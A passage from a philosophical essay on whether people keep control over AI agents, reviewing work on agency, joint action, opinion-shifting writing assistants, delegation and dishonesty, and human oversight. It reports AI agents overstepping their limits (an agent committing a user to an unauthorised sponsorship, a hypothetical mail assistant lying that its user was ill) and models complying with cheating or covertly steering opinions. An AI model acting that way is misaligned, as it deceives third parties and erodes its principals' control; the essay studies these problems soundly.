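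But he could have required his approval before the program published anything about a named person. He lacked control because of how he had set up the program, and a different arrangement between the two would have left him with more. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends letting users limit an AI agent's resources, tools and range of tasks without specifying each action, as planners of drone flights already do. The research leader can fix some aspects of a reply and set limits on others. The conclusion should therefore be that people don't control the aspects of an outcome that nobody fixed or limited. This is true, but much weaker than the claim that sharing a decision excludes control.

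### Which kind of system is an AI agent?

Soltanzadeh grants that tracing can apply where people and machines are functionally independent of each other, and that meaningful human control may therefore suit autonomous systems such as certain weapons. He also reports doubts about this from other writers, who point out that the technology around a weapon's operators affects their judgment. He is mainly concerned with closer partnerships, such as an officer with a radar set.

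On Wednesday the mail assistant acted like the weapon, because it refused the invitation while the research leader was teaching and she took no part in that step. On Friday it was closer to the radar, because she decided on exceptions to her rule after reading its summary of the week. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) draws a similar distinction between delegated agency, in which a system acts for a principal within a stated authority and scope, and symbiotic agency, in which the system is also continuously coupled to the principal and learns what matters to them. The same assistant can act in both ways in one week, so the concession covers only part of its work.

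Functional independence is also a poor guide to control. Suppose a second assistant never sends anything and only suggests phrases while the research leader types. Nobody could then tell who wrote which sentence in her letters, which is what worries Soltanzadeh, but she could delete any phrase before sending the letter. The independent assistant's contribution is easy to identify, but the letter has already been sent by the time she identifies it.

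### From the radar set to the army

Soltanzadeh rejects the hybrid-agency thesis, which credits agency only to the combination of people and technology. He finds the thesis in Latour and two other theorists of technology, Karen Barad and Peter-Paul Verbeek, and gives two reasons against it.

The thesis that only the combination of human and machine acts faces two objections. The first is that courts need to hold individuals liable for what they do, and the thesis leaves no individual to hold liable. The second is that the combination can be part of a larger one. Suppose an operator with a radar set detects an incoming missile. The two belong to a unit whose commander fires an interceptor, the unit belongs to an army, and the army may have allies. Each time we find a larger combination, the thesis attributes agency to it and denies agency to everything inside, until only an alliance of states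 acts.

A defender could reply to the first objection that inconvenience to lawyers doesn't make a theory false. That reply wouldn't much trouble Soltanzadeh, who is openly a pragmatist and wants a concept of agency that is useful for governing technology. The second objection is more serious. According to the thesis, the operator and her radar set have agency together when we consider only the two of them, but lose it when we also consider the commander, although nothing about the pair has changed.

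His solution is to allow agency at several levels at once. The radar set has some agency because it affects what the operator perceives. The operator and radar set together have some because they affect what the commander believes, and the commander and the unit have some too. This is sensible, but it makes his second step harder to defend. He says that a commander who orders a soldier to shoot down an object has a higher degree of agency than the soldier or the weapon, because she set the goal. If so, at least one feature of the outcome does trace back to her, however many devices helped produce it.

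The hybrid-agency thesis wouldn't rule out human control even if it were true. Suppose only the research leader and the assistant together can decline an invitation. If the pair declines when the research leader says "decline" and accepts when she says "accept", she controls the pair's answer.

### Six channels

Soltanzadeh proposes that an agent is anything whose impact plays a role in the activities of those who attribute agency, regardless of its inner capacities. An asteroid that hits a planet beyond the Milky Way is not an agent because it makes no difference to anybody here, and the same is true of an alien hermit who thinks profound thoughts on a remote world. Dice are agents while someone is using them to choose what to wear. An ultrasound machine is an agent for the doctor who relies on its images, but not for a colleague who looks at the same images and goes by her own judgment.

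Impact comes in degrees and travels through what he calls six channels. Here they are for the refusal to the small college.

| Channel | What it covers | The refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal setting | Forming the intention that something be done | The research leader wants to turn down summer travel |
| Sensation | Gathering information | The assistant reads the invitation and the university calendar |
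| Evaluation | Working out what the information means | The assistant judges that the date falls outside term |
| Action | Changing something in the world | The assistant sends the letter through the mail server |
| Design | Engineering the system beforehand | A company trains the model and picks its default tone |
| Regulation | Deliberately setting norms | The university decides what staff may disclose |

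The first four belong to the use of a system, and the assistant does most of the work in three of them. Soltanzadeh warns against reading too much into that, because channels differ in weight and the time someone spends on a task doesn't measure her agency. Traditionally, whoever sets the goal has had the most agency. But he thinks AI is changing this, since a commander who simply follows a system's identification of targets has less impact than the system. The research leader could lose impact in a similar way without giving up any decision. If the assistant judges which messages need her attention, she won't set goals about the others because she won't know they exist.

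The list is a good way to find places where someone might exercise control, but it doesn't measure control, because impact covers only what actually makes a difference. Suppose the university's computing office can block any outgoing message but has never had reason to. The office has had little or no impact on the research leader's letters, like the ultrasound machine that the second doctor ignored, but it controls whether they are sent. A wrong date in the calendar may cause a dozen mistaken refusals without controlling anything.

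Soltanzadeh ends by suggesting that people can have a high degree of agency through design and regulation even where technical systems have more agency during use. He avoids calling this control, but if a company changes the default tone and the letters become more polite, it controls their tone in the ordinary sense of the word.

### Acting together

We could also describe the pair as partners. Michael Bratman asked how two people taking a walk together differ from two strangers who happen to be walking side by side. Yao lists five conditions from Bratman's 1992 account, and we can check each against the research leader and her assistant.

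- Each intends that they do the thing together. The research leader intends to have certain invitations declined. She needn't intend that she and the assistant decline them jointly, and the arrangement works just as well if she doesn't.
- Each one's plan has a place for the other's part. Hers does, because she relies on the assistant to recognise the invitations. In a thin sense the assistant's does too, if its written plan includes a line such as "ask her about the funder".
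- Each adjusts to the other as they go along. She adds exceptions on Fridays, and the assistant applies them afterwards. While she is teaching, she isn't adjusting to anything it does.
- Each stays committed for as long as the other does. The assistant is certainly persistent. But if she retired and forgot to switch it off, it would go on declining invitations for her, so its persistence doesn't depend on hers.
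- All of this is common knowledge between them. She doesn't know how the assistant applies the phrase "low priority", let alone whether it has any record of her not knowing.

Yao concludes that AI agents create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. They imitate responsiveness and persistence well enough that people trust them as they would a competent colleague. This could indirectly weaken human control, because people who think they have a partner won't explain what a partner would already know. Yao's claim that current systems can't form the intentions Bratman requires is less well supported, since the paper's only citation for it dates from 2004.

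Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, reaches the same verdict without that assumption, by considering what the passenger must intend. For a self-driving car to do its job, it must drive to the destination, and the passenger must intend to use it to get there. Neither has to intend that the two of them drive there together. So even a car with a full set of intentions needn't be acting together with its passenger. Köhler adds that two rival theories would make it even harder to count them as acting together. Margaret Gilbert thinks that people who act together take on obligations to each other, which only a being capable of obligation can do. John Searle thinks "we intend" expresses a biological attitude that can't be reduced to anything simpler. Zhang and Varshney favour Sebastian Rödl's account, which requires each partner to be aware of the other's awareness.

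The research leader and her assistant could share decisions as partners and still have a chain of command. Köhler discusses the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's account, in which one party has authority over the other. The one in authority intends the other to adopt her orders as part of his plans, he intends to adopt them, and both know this. Köhler thinks that AI fails to meet this version too, because it keeps the first condition of Bratman's account. People do meet it, though. A ship's crew acts together, and the captain decides where the ship goes. So even fully shared action wouldn't show that nobody is in control.

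### The child with the rake

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, builds on this kind of hierarchy by distinguishing four grades of agency. A basic agent pursues goals based on how it represents its surroundings, and a principled agent does so within rules. An agent is supervised and deferential if some authority watches it and can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can also understand criticism and either defend what it did or change its behavior. Nyholm thinks self-driving cars, much like small children, have the first three grades of agency but not the last.

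According to Nyholm, whether a supervised agent acts alone or collaborates depends on who initiated the activity. A child who plays with her toys while a parent watches is acting alone. If the parent tells her to rake the leaves and checks that she does it properly, the two are collaborating, even though the child does most of the work. In another example of collaboration, an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, and the child carries the gun. Nyholm classes cars and military robots with the child who rakes, since their goals come from the people who supervise them.

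The mail assistant gets its goals from the research leader, so it meets half of this description. The other half is doubtful, because although she can switch it off, she reads its letters only on Fridays. Nyholm bases one of his cases on the fatal Tesla crash of 2016. In his version the driver "would take over" if necessary, but the real driver didn't. Nyholm says that his account covers technology that people can control, update or at least stop, and that systems beyond anyone's control would need a different account. So his account describes what control looks like where it exists, and we can't use it to show that an AI agent is under control.

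Nyholm also asks who can stop the system, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who broadly understands how it works. For the mail assistant, these roles are divided. The research leader can stop it, it follows her preferences about invitations and the company's about tone, and possibly nobody observes it while it runs. Nyholm notices the same division in self-driving cars, where the traveller sets the goal and the manufacturer determines how the car reaches it. He describes the car as collaborating with both.

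Köhler accepts that AI systems have supervised agency but denies that this amounts to collaboration. People use police dogs to find drugs and horses to travel, and we don't need a theory of teamwork to understand this, even though the animals act on their own to some extent. The dog is an instrument. Its trainer must make sure that it is fit for the job and that the handler knows the risks and can keep reasonable control. Köhler would hold AI developers to stricter standards than dog trainers, because they have more say in what their product is like. This seems the better description of the mail assistant. It doesn't require intentions that nobody can verify, and it implies that makers and users have to secure control, because an instrument, like a badly trained dog, can be hard to control.

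### Acting in someone's name

When a company's spokesperson reads out a statement, the company has announced something. The American philosopher Kirk Ludwig uses the term "proxy agency" for cases like this, where one party's action counts as another's. He explains it through roles that people set up and accept together. The spokesperson's words count as the company's because she has been given that role. If a passer-by read out the same statement, the company would not have announced anything.

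This fits the mail assistant in a way that the dog doesn't, because the assistant's letters go out in the research leader's name and the organiser at the small college believes he has her answer. It also clearly separates attribution from control, since a client can be bound by a contract that his lawyer signed and he never read. The client still controls the lawyer's role, because he decides whom to appoint, for what purposes and for how long.

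Yao discusses a case where this went wrong with software. According to a *New York Times* report of March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

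Yao writes that in such cases the person controls the "what" and the AI agent controls the "how". Here the "how" included a debt. Heyneman ended up paying only a fraction of it because it was uncertain whether the promise counted as his, but he had controlled neither the promise nor its size. A human assistant might have made the same mistake, but would probably have worried about his job. Baum and colleagues note that the economic theory of delegation assumes an agent with interests of its own, which the principal can align with hers through incentives, and that this assumption doesn't carry over to AI agents. Limits on an AI agent's role therefore have to work in some other way. Heyneman had a limit in mind, but it did very little because he left it unspoken. He could have withheld the power to commit him to any payment, or the people on the other side could have known that the software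 had no such authority.

### Keeping the word "agent" for people

All these descriptions apply some of the vocabulary of action to the software. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, would reserve both "agent" and "moral agent" for humans. They criticise the philosophers Deborah Johnson, Verbeek and Luciano Floridi, who use the words more widely. Floridi calls a system an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive, and a moral agent if what it does has morally good or bad consequences. Whether a system has those three properties depends on how closely we look. A program that screens job applications seems to have them if we watch only the applications going in and the scores coming out. Floridi doesn't hold such a program responsible, because it has no intentions, but he calls it accountable, meaning that we may modify, disconnect or delete it.

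Fritz and colleagues want separate terms for a program's causal part in a harm and a person's responsibility for it, so that the two don't get confused. They don't deny that software has moral effects. They connect the distinction to an older dispute about whether we can translate talk of actions into talk of physical causes. "She opened the window to air the room" gives a purpose, while "the window opened because of a gust of wind" gives only a cause. If a single term covers both, we can easily forget to ask who had the purpose.

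That is a reasonable precaution, but it conflicts with Soltanzadeh's account, in which a radar set or even dice can be agents. Whoever is right about the word, reserving it for people doesn't give any of them control. Fritz and colleagues list eight candidates for responsibility when a machine-learning system does harm: the system itself, its users, their managers, the organisation, the data scientists, the people who supplied the training data, the software engineers and the developers of the underlying algorithms. One of their examples is a program that Amazon built to rate job applicants. It marked down applications that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon never fully managed to stop it from discriminating and eventually shut it down. The company controlled whether the program ran without reliably controlling how it judged applicants.

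## Does working with software change what people intend?

Whether summer invitations are refused depends on what the research leader wants, but the mail assistant's dull summaries may have influenced what she wants. If the summaries had been livelier, she might have wanted to go.

We can detect such an influence by reversing Woodward's test, in which we change her rule and see whether the letters change. We keep her mail the same, change the software, and see whether her rule changes.

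People can be influenced without losing control. A weather forecast changes what people intend to wear, but forecasters don't control how people dress. Philosophers who ask when an outside influence makes an intention less a person's own have mostly debated cases of brainwashing.

### The dean and the brainwashers

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. One addict craves a drug but wishes the craving didn't move him to act. Another is just as addicted but glad of it, and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thought that the second man takes the drug of his own free will because he acts on the desire he wants to act on, regardless of how he came to have it. By this standard, the research leader's rule is her own if she stands by it on reflection, however much the summaries influenced it.

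Alfred Mele objected in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) with a story about two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because, after years of thought, she values that life. Beth is just as gifted but has other interests. Her dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up, examines her new priorities and wholeheartedly approves. Mele thinks that Ann governs herself and Beth doesn't, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and revise her values, and she can't now shed the new ones. Frankfurt accepted that a person with a manipulated character can be fully responsible for acting on it. He replied that circumstances we didn't choose have shaped all of us.

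He may be right about responsibility, but Beth's case looks different if we ask about control. If the dean had wanted a violinist, she would now be practising scales just as enthusiastically. What she does at work depends on her intentions, which depend on him. With the mail assistant, though, there may be nobody in the dean's position. If its dull summaries are an accident of training, the research leader has lost some control over how she spends her summers, and nobody has gained it.

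Mele's conditions also show that most software is far from brainwashing. A suggestion on a screen doesn't bypass the user's judgment, since she normally reads it before accepting it and can change her mind later. But she may judge less well than usual while suggestions keep appearing.

### Intentions that software helps to finish

A speaker at a conference is explaining that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but hard to read, and can't find the right word for his writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker uses it because it matches what they think. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) proposes that generative software increasingly does what the colleague did. The paper calls the result "midtention" because it lies between an intention formed from within and a mental process that extends into outside objects.

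The idea of extended processes comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In their best-known example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. They argue that the notebook is part of his memory. Unlike a notebook, which is passive, a language model produces new text that fits the writer's apparent aim. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo deny that the model has aims of its own. They call its output "purpose-structured" because the model was trained on text that people wrote for their own purposes.

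By their definition, midtention occurs when a system's contributions become part of a person's intentional act of producing something, and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over it. Someone writing a letter with software, for example, has to adopt what the software produces as part of what she is trying to say. It isn't enough that they both work on the letter.

Such cases vary in two ways:

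- Depth is how finely the two contributions interlock. If someone requests a whole letter and then revises it, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call that a conversation. Midtention begins below the level of complete units, for example with single words as she types. Deeper still would be a device connected to her brain, which they call "introtension" and consider well out of reach for now.
- Width is how much the system takes into account. It may use only the last word, the whole text, the documents she has chosen to cite, or everything she has ever written and read. ChatGPT completed the sentence about Deleuze with "dense and abstract for some readers", but they suggest that a model tuned to the speaker's own papers and messages could have supplied "abstruse".

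The assistant wrote and sent the whole letter refusing the small college while the research leader was teaching, so the refusal was not midtention. An assistant that suggests phrases while she types would be a better example.

The word "constitutive" is one weakness of the proposal. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa responded to the argument about Otto by objecting that something can affect a person's thinking without being part of it. The same objection applies here, since we can describe the Deleuze conversation completely by saying that a colleague suggested a word and the speaker chose it. We don't need to settle which description is right to assess control, because on either one a different suggestion might have led to a different sentence, and nobody would have noticed a decision being made.

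In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, Noller (2025) holds a related view of AI as part of human agency and discusses critics who consider such theories too optimistic. Aagaard calls the assumption that people and technology work together for the user's benefit a "dogma of harmony", and points to bad habits and lost skills. Slaby describes "mind invasion", in which institutions shape people's feelings and habits, often against their earlier inclinations. Haraldsen adds that many digital products serve corporate interests that conflict with the user's.

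Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also worry about commercial influence. In their example, a diner is hesitating over the wine when her smart glasses recommend a white that suits both the fish and her taste. She orders it happily. Two other wines on the list would have suited her equally well, but this one's producer had paid for the recommendation. They fear an "intention economy", in which companies sell the chance to influence people who are about to make a decision. Better personalisation makes this influence harder to notice, because a system that closely matches the diner's tastes may also serve its maker's business partners.

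### Co-writing with an opinionated assistant

Several experiments have varied the software people use and measured their views afterwards. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. One group's assistant had been secretly instructed to argue that social media is good, and another group's to argue that it is bad. Everyone then answered a survey about their own views, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the texts.

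*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who wrote with a biased assistant were twice as likely as the control group to write a paragraph agreeing with it. The assistant also affected their survey answers.

Members of the same group published a larger study in March 2026, with more than 2,500 participants in two experiments. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than people who didn't. This included people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of the participants who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

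The result for people who rejected every suggestion matters most for control, because a writer who deletes each sentence she disagrees with has complete control over her text, yet her opinion may still change. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, showing each a replay of their session, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions.

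Writers normally search their memory for something to say and then look for the words. In these sessions, a suggestion often arrived before they had finished thinking, so they began to judge whether they agreed with it and built on it if they did. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing". Topics the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writers had accepted directly. Some of this overlap may come from the writers influencing the suggestions, since the assistant continues what they have already begun. The writers didn't notice the assistant's influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

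These studies show what a biased assistant can do, and an ordinary one may have less effect. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3 tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side, so Jakesch and colleagues had to insert a hidden reminder before the writer's latest sentence to keep the model arguing for its assigned side. Bhat and colleagues also used a model based on GPT-3, and chose an extreme case to make the mechanism visible. Newer models write better, which could make their suggestions more persuasive, but their makers may have less interest in pushing one side of a debate.

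Warning people about AI errors has had mixed results. Science News reports that a disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's "can make mistakes" did not protect the writers. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found, in three experiments with about 600 people, that a warning made participants less likely to pick up an AI's bias. They classified images of tissue samples as healthy or diseased, usually with AI recommendations at first and then alone. The results may differ because participants could check a recommendation against the colours in the image, whereas an opinion on the death penalty can't be checked that way.

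Mor Naaman, who worked on the co-writing studies, writes down his thoughts before using AI, but committing to a view early gives limited protection against its influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of trials when the algorithm disagreed with them, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. These participants at least had their own answer to compare with the algorithm's, which a writer reacting to AI suggestions often doesn't.

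### Vague goals and cheating

The kind of instruction software accepts can also affect what people intend. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which people privately roll a die and report the result. They earn as many cents as the number they report, so they can earn more by lying. In two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, some people reported ten rolls themselves and others instructed a machine to do it.

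| Who reported, and how | What the person chose | Honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person | Each number reported | About 95% |
| A machine with rules | What to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine with training data | One of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, so the groups should have been about equally honest beforehand. They think that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. That is harder to avoid when writing "if the roll is a two, report a six" than when turning a dial towards profit and leaving the method to the machine. In the second experiment people could choose whether to delegate, and the pattern among those who did was almost the same.

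The 15% figure counts participants in the dial condition as honest only if they chose the extreme setting for accuracy. Anyone who set the dial one notch towards profit was classed as a partial cheat, though they may have seen this as a compromise and had no definite plan to misreport anything. The main results held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of these categories, so the classification alone doesn't explain the effect. Still, the dial may have worked less by turning honest intentions into dishonest ones than by letting people act without forming either.

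The effect was smaller when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as they do with AI agents. Of 390 participants who wrote such instructions, about 25% asked for some cheating by their own account, roughly as many as with explicit rules, though independent raters put the figure at 40%. Participants didn't clearly ask for more cheating when they knew a machine rather than a person would carry out the instructions. But it is hard to give vague instructions about a die roll. The research leader's request was much closer to the dial. She asked the mail assistant to get her colleague's visit moved, and it told him she was ill, without her ever having to consider whether she was willing to lie.

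A human assistant might have refused to cheat, which would have given the principal a chance to reconsider what she wanted. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, about half of the people instructed to cheat as much as possible refused, even though they were paid to comply. The language models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) overwhelmingly complied, though more recent models may behave differently. The most effective remedy the researchers found was a strongly worded ban on the specific form of cheating, which requires someone to anticipate that form.

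Delegation can make people behave better as well as worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more prosocial behavior when people delegate in a game where players can pay into a common fund and everyone risks a loss if the fund falls short. So the effect of delegating seems to depend on the task and on what the software requires people to decide.

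### Measuring the feeling of control

The co-writers said they felt in control. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. A common explanation is that the brain predicts an action's result and compares the prediction with what happens. If you press a light switch and the room brightens, the result matches the prediction and you feel that you turned on the light.

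Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, but the answers may reflect what people think they ought to say. So researchers also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) describes it as the tendency to perceive the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than the time between events that involve no voluntary action.

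In a typical experiment, a participant presses a key whenever she likes and hears a tone 250 milliseconds later. She watches a clock like the one Libet used and reports where the hand was when she pressed the key or when she heard the tone. The researchers compare these reports with her reports from trials with only a key press or only a tone. If she places the press 15 milliseconds later and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier in the combined trials, she perceives the interval as 190 milliseconds, and the 60-millisecond difference is the binding effect. In simpler versions, she estimates the length of the interval.

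Automation can weaken both binding and the feeling of control. In a 2012 study, Bruno Berberian and colleagues had people supervise a simulated aircraft, and the more the autopilot did, the less binding they showed and the less control they reported. People who write with current language models still report high control. Bhat and colleagues found this in their interviews, and *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) cites earlier studies with the same result. This evidence is self-reported, and binding would be hard to measure in writers because composing a paragraph isn't a single key press with a single effect.

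Kong suggests why the results differ. Most experiments measure whether people feel that they control a movement or its effects. Kong proposes a third level, the sense of having originated a decision, and argues that generative AI mainly affects this one. A writer who presses the tab key to accept a sentence controls her finger and the text on the screen, but the usual measures don't show whether she originated the opinion the sentence expresses. Some evidence suggests that binding responds to what happens before an action. Emilie Caspar and colleagues found in 2016 that coercion reduces it, even though people carry out the action normally.

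### Can the feeling support the theory?

Tiebosch's (2024) master's thesis, *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that research on the sense of agency supports the tracking condition. If control means that a system follows a person's reasons, not that she operates it directly, then people should feel in control even when a system overrides them, as long as it serves their larger aims.

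Some experiments suggest that people's sense of agency depends on how well a system matches their intentions. Tiebosch reports work by Wen and colleagues in which people had a stronger sense of agency when a computer's help improved their performance, even though it reduced their direct control. In a later study, a system could act against people's immediate intentions without weakening their sense of agency, as long as it served their broader ones. This resembles Lucy's car, which swerves around a wreck in the fog although she wants to drive straight ahead. Aoyagi and colleagues found that the sense of agency can even grow when people haven't caused an action at all, if the system acts in line with their aims. Tiebosch also uses the match with people's intentions to explain cases where automation reduces the sense of agency, as in the flight simulator.

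But the same results also support a less welcome explanation, that people feel in control when things go well. If so, the feeling is a sign of success, and a system can succeed without tracking anyone's reasons. Kong also lists problems with the measurements. Binding may result from predictability or from seeing one event as the cause of another, and it often doesn't correlate with what people say about their control. The two agreed in Berberian's study, but that isn't typical. And feeling in control can't show that someone meets the tracing condition, because a person can feel fully in control of a system she badly misunderstands.

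Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, make the more basic objection that our sense of agency doesn't detect whether somebody else has shaped our goals. It evolved as a rough guide to which events we cause, and it works well for telling our own arm movement from a push. If the brain compares what we expected with what happened, software can produce a match, and with it a feeling of control, by doing what we want or by changing what we want.

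Mitelut and colleagues go further and argue that a sufficiently capable system built to satisfy human intentions will tend to change them, because simple, predictable intentions are easier to satisfy. They support this with simulations in which a program recommends actions to simple learners. The program could drastically change the learners' goals by influencing their values, even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than everything else acting on them. The simulations show that such drift is possible, but not how likely it is in people, whose friends, habits and moods also affect what they want.

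The feeling is still useful despite their objection. If the research leader feels that the assistant keeps working against her, she is probably right, and the company should want to know. But when she feels in control, she may not have noticed what is influencing her.

### What would people say if they knew?

People often welcome the influence of software. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, participants wrote a paragraph stating their opinion, edited an AI version until they were satisfied with it, and then chose between the two. They preferred the edited AI version in 2,835 of 4,503 cases, or 63%. In 1,477 of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph. They had already written their own, so convenience alone probably doesn't explain the choice. By Frankfurt's standard, these people identify with the result.

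But most people in the 2026 co-writing study also called biased suggestions balanced. Their approval is weak evidence because they didn't know what they were approving. The philosopher John Christman proposed a stricter standard, under which a desire passes only if the person would not have resisted the way she came to have it, had she paid attention to that process. The word "abstruse" easily meets this standard. The diner would probably object to the wine when she learned about the payment, even if she liked it.

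People therefore often care about how a result comes about, and may judge that separately from the result itself. The university might, for example, set its writing assistant to suggest words like "analytical" in references for women, because staff tend to choose words like "warm". Some staff would be grateful and others would resent the interference, though both groups might agree that the references had become fairer. If the university tells staff about the setting, those who object can at least switch it off or argue about it.

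Opinions are harder, because the assistant may have given someone a good reason. In the 2026 study, for example, it suggested that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A writer convinced by that argument could reasonably keep her new opinion after learning about the bias, as long as she also considered the arguments the assistant had left out. She would have less reason to keep it if she had only become used to the conclusion.

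Researchers could test this by telling participants exactly how the assistant was biased, showing them the other side, and asking for their views again a week later. The research leader can run a much easier version by reading the originals of twenty invitations from last summer, instead of the summaries, and marking the ones she would have accepted. If there are none, the summaries did her no harm, but if there are six, she should rewrite the rule and probably find out why the assistant made those six sound dull.

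## Can people supervise AI agents while they work?

The research leader reads her mail assistant's letters on Fridays, which was too late for the small college. She could instead watch the assistant work and step in before a bad letter goes out. Most people who call for human oversight seem to mean something like this, and some laws require it. Watching helps only if she notices the bad letter in time and can stop it.

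### What a supervisor needs

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has all of the following:

- causal power, meaning that she can influence the system in ways that matter for her task;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the system, its current state, the ways she could intervene and what would happen if she did;
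- self-control, meaning that she can direct her own attention and actions, as someone having a seizure can't;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she is willing to do what her role requires.

The administrator who watches the assistant's outgoing mail may be alert all day and keen to prevent leaks, but he lacks causal power, because he can't recall a letter, and epistemic access, because he doesn't know which results are secret. A recall button would give him some power, but he might well recall the wrong letters. Sterz and colleagues add that some settings require less power or knowledge than others. For example, he needs only a calendar to spot a wrong date in a letter, but he has to know the group's unpublished work to spot a leak.

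According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), designers may be unable to stop an overseer with bad intentions, but they can make the work more satisfying, which may improve overseers' intentions. Giving people a real choice may also matter. *Don't blame me* (2026), a drone experiment, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. They may have known as much as the others, but people who think they can't change the outcome have little reason to keep monitoring.

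### Dials, cockpits and government offices

Psychologists knew long before AI agents that attention fades. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps, a task modelled on radar operators' work. Within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of the jumps. By the 1990s researchers were writing about automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to overlook problems because the machine raised no alarm, and to follow recommendations that other evidence contradicts. Lisanne Bainbridge had pointed out in 1983 that automation also deprives operators of practice, although they still have to take over when the machine can't handle something.

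Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, used such findings to criticize rules that require human oversight. In 2022 he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. He thinks the rules give false assurance. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes, and if the person misses them, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

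A poor check is better than none if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, since even a tired reviewer catches some errors. But Green's argument is about cases where people accept the algorithm because they are promised a reviewer, and in those cases a poor check can do harm.

### Every step, or the pattern

Even a supervisor of AI agents who never stopped paying attention would face a dilemma that Baum and colleagues describe. Approving every action defeats the purpose of delegating, but looking only at patterns lets some harm happen before a pattern is visible.

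At thirty messages an hour, the research leader would spend half her working day on approvals even if reading each message and its draft reply took only one minute. Checking a reply for hints of an unpublished result could take longer than writing it herself. Even then, she would probably miss that most of the people the assistant turns away are students. A summary of the week's refusals could show her that on Friday, but by then the students would have gone without help.

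*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) lists further ways AI agents make a supervisor's job harder. She may see only the final result, although the mistake happened several steps earlier, in a search or a call to another company's service. That company may hold the records she needs. The agent may also act faster than she can read, or give a confident account of its work that encourages automation bias. The list comes from a three-day workshop with thirty experts in March 2026, so it reflects informed opinion and doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

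A supervisor can also choose a middle course between approving everything and waiting for patterns, such as approving only the risky steps, watching the work and interrupting it, or checking the plan before the AI agent starts. Baum and colleagues accept that people should still step in during a run, if conditions set beforehand determine when. Software developers already use all these methods, and their tools record much of what they do, so most of the evidence comes from them.

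### What developers approve

Claude Code is an AI agent for programming made by the company Anthropic. Until August 2026 its default setting was to ask the user before it took an action such as changing a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let it run without any such approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the user's message until the AI agent stops.)

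Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee AI agents, but have switched from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. But another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. Some of the extra interruptions may also be objections that users would previously have made by clicking "no" on approval requests they have since switched off. And we can't tell from the number of interruptions how many problems people missed.

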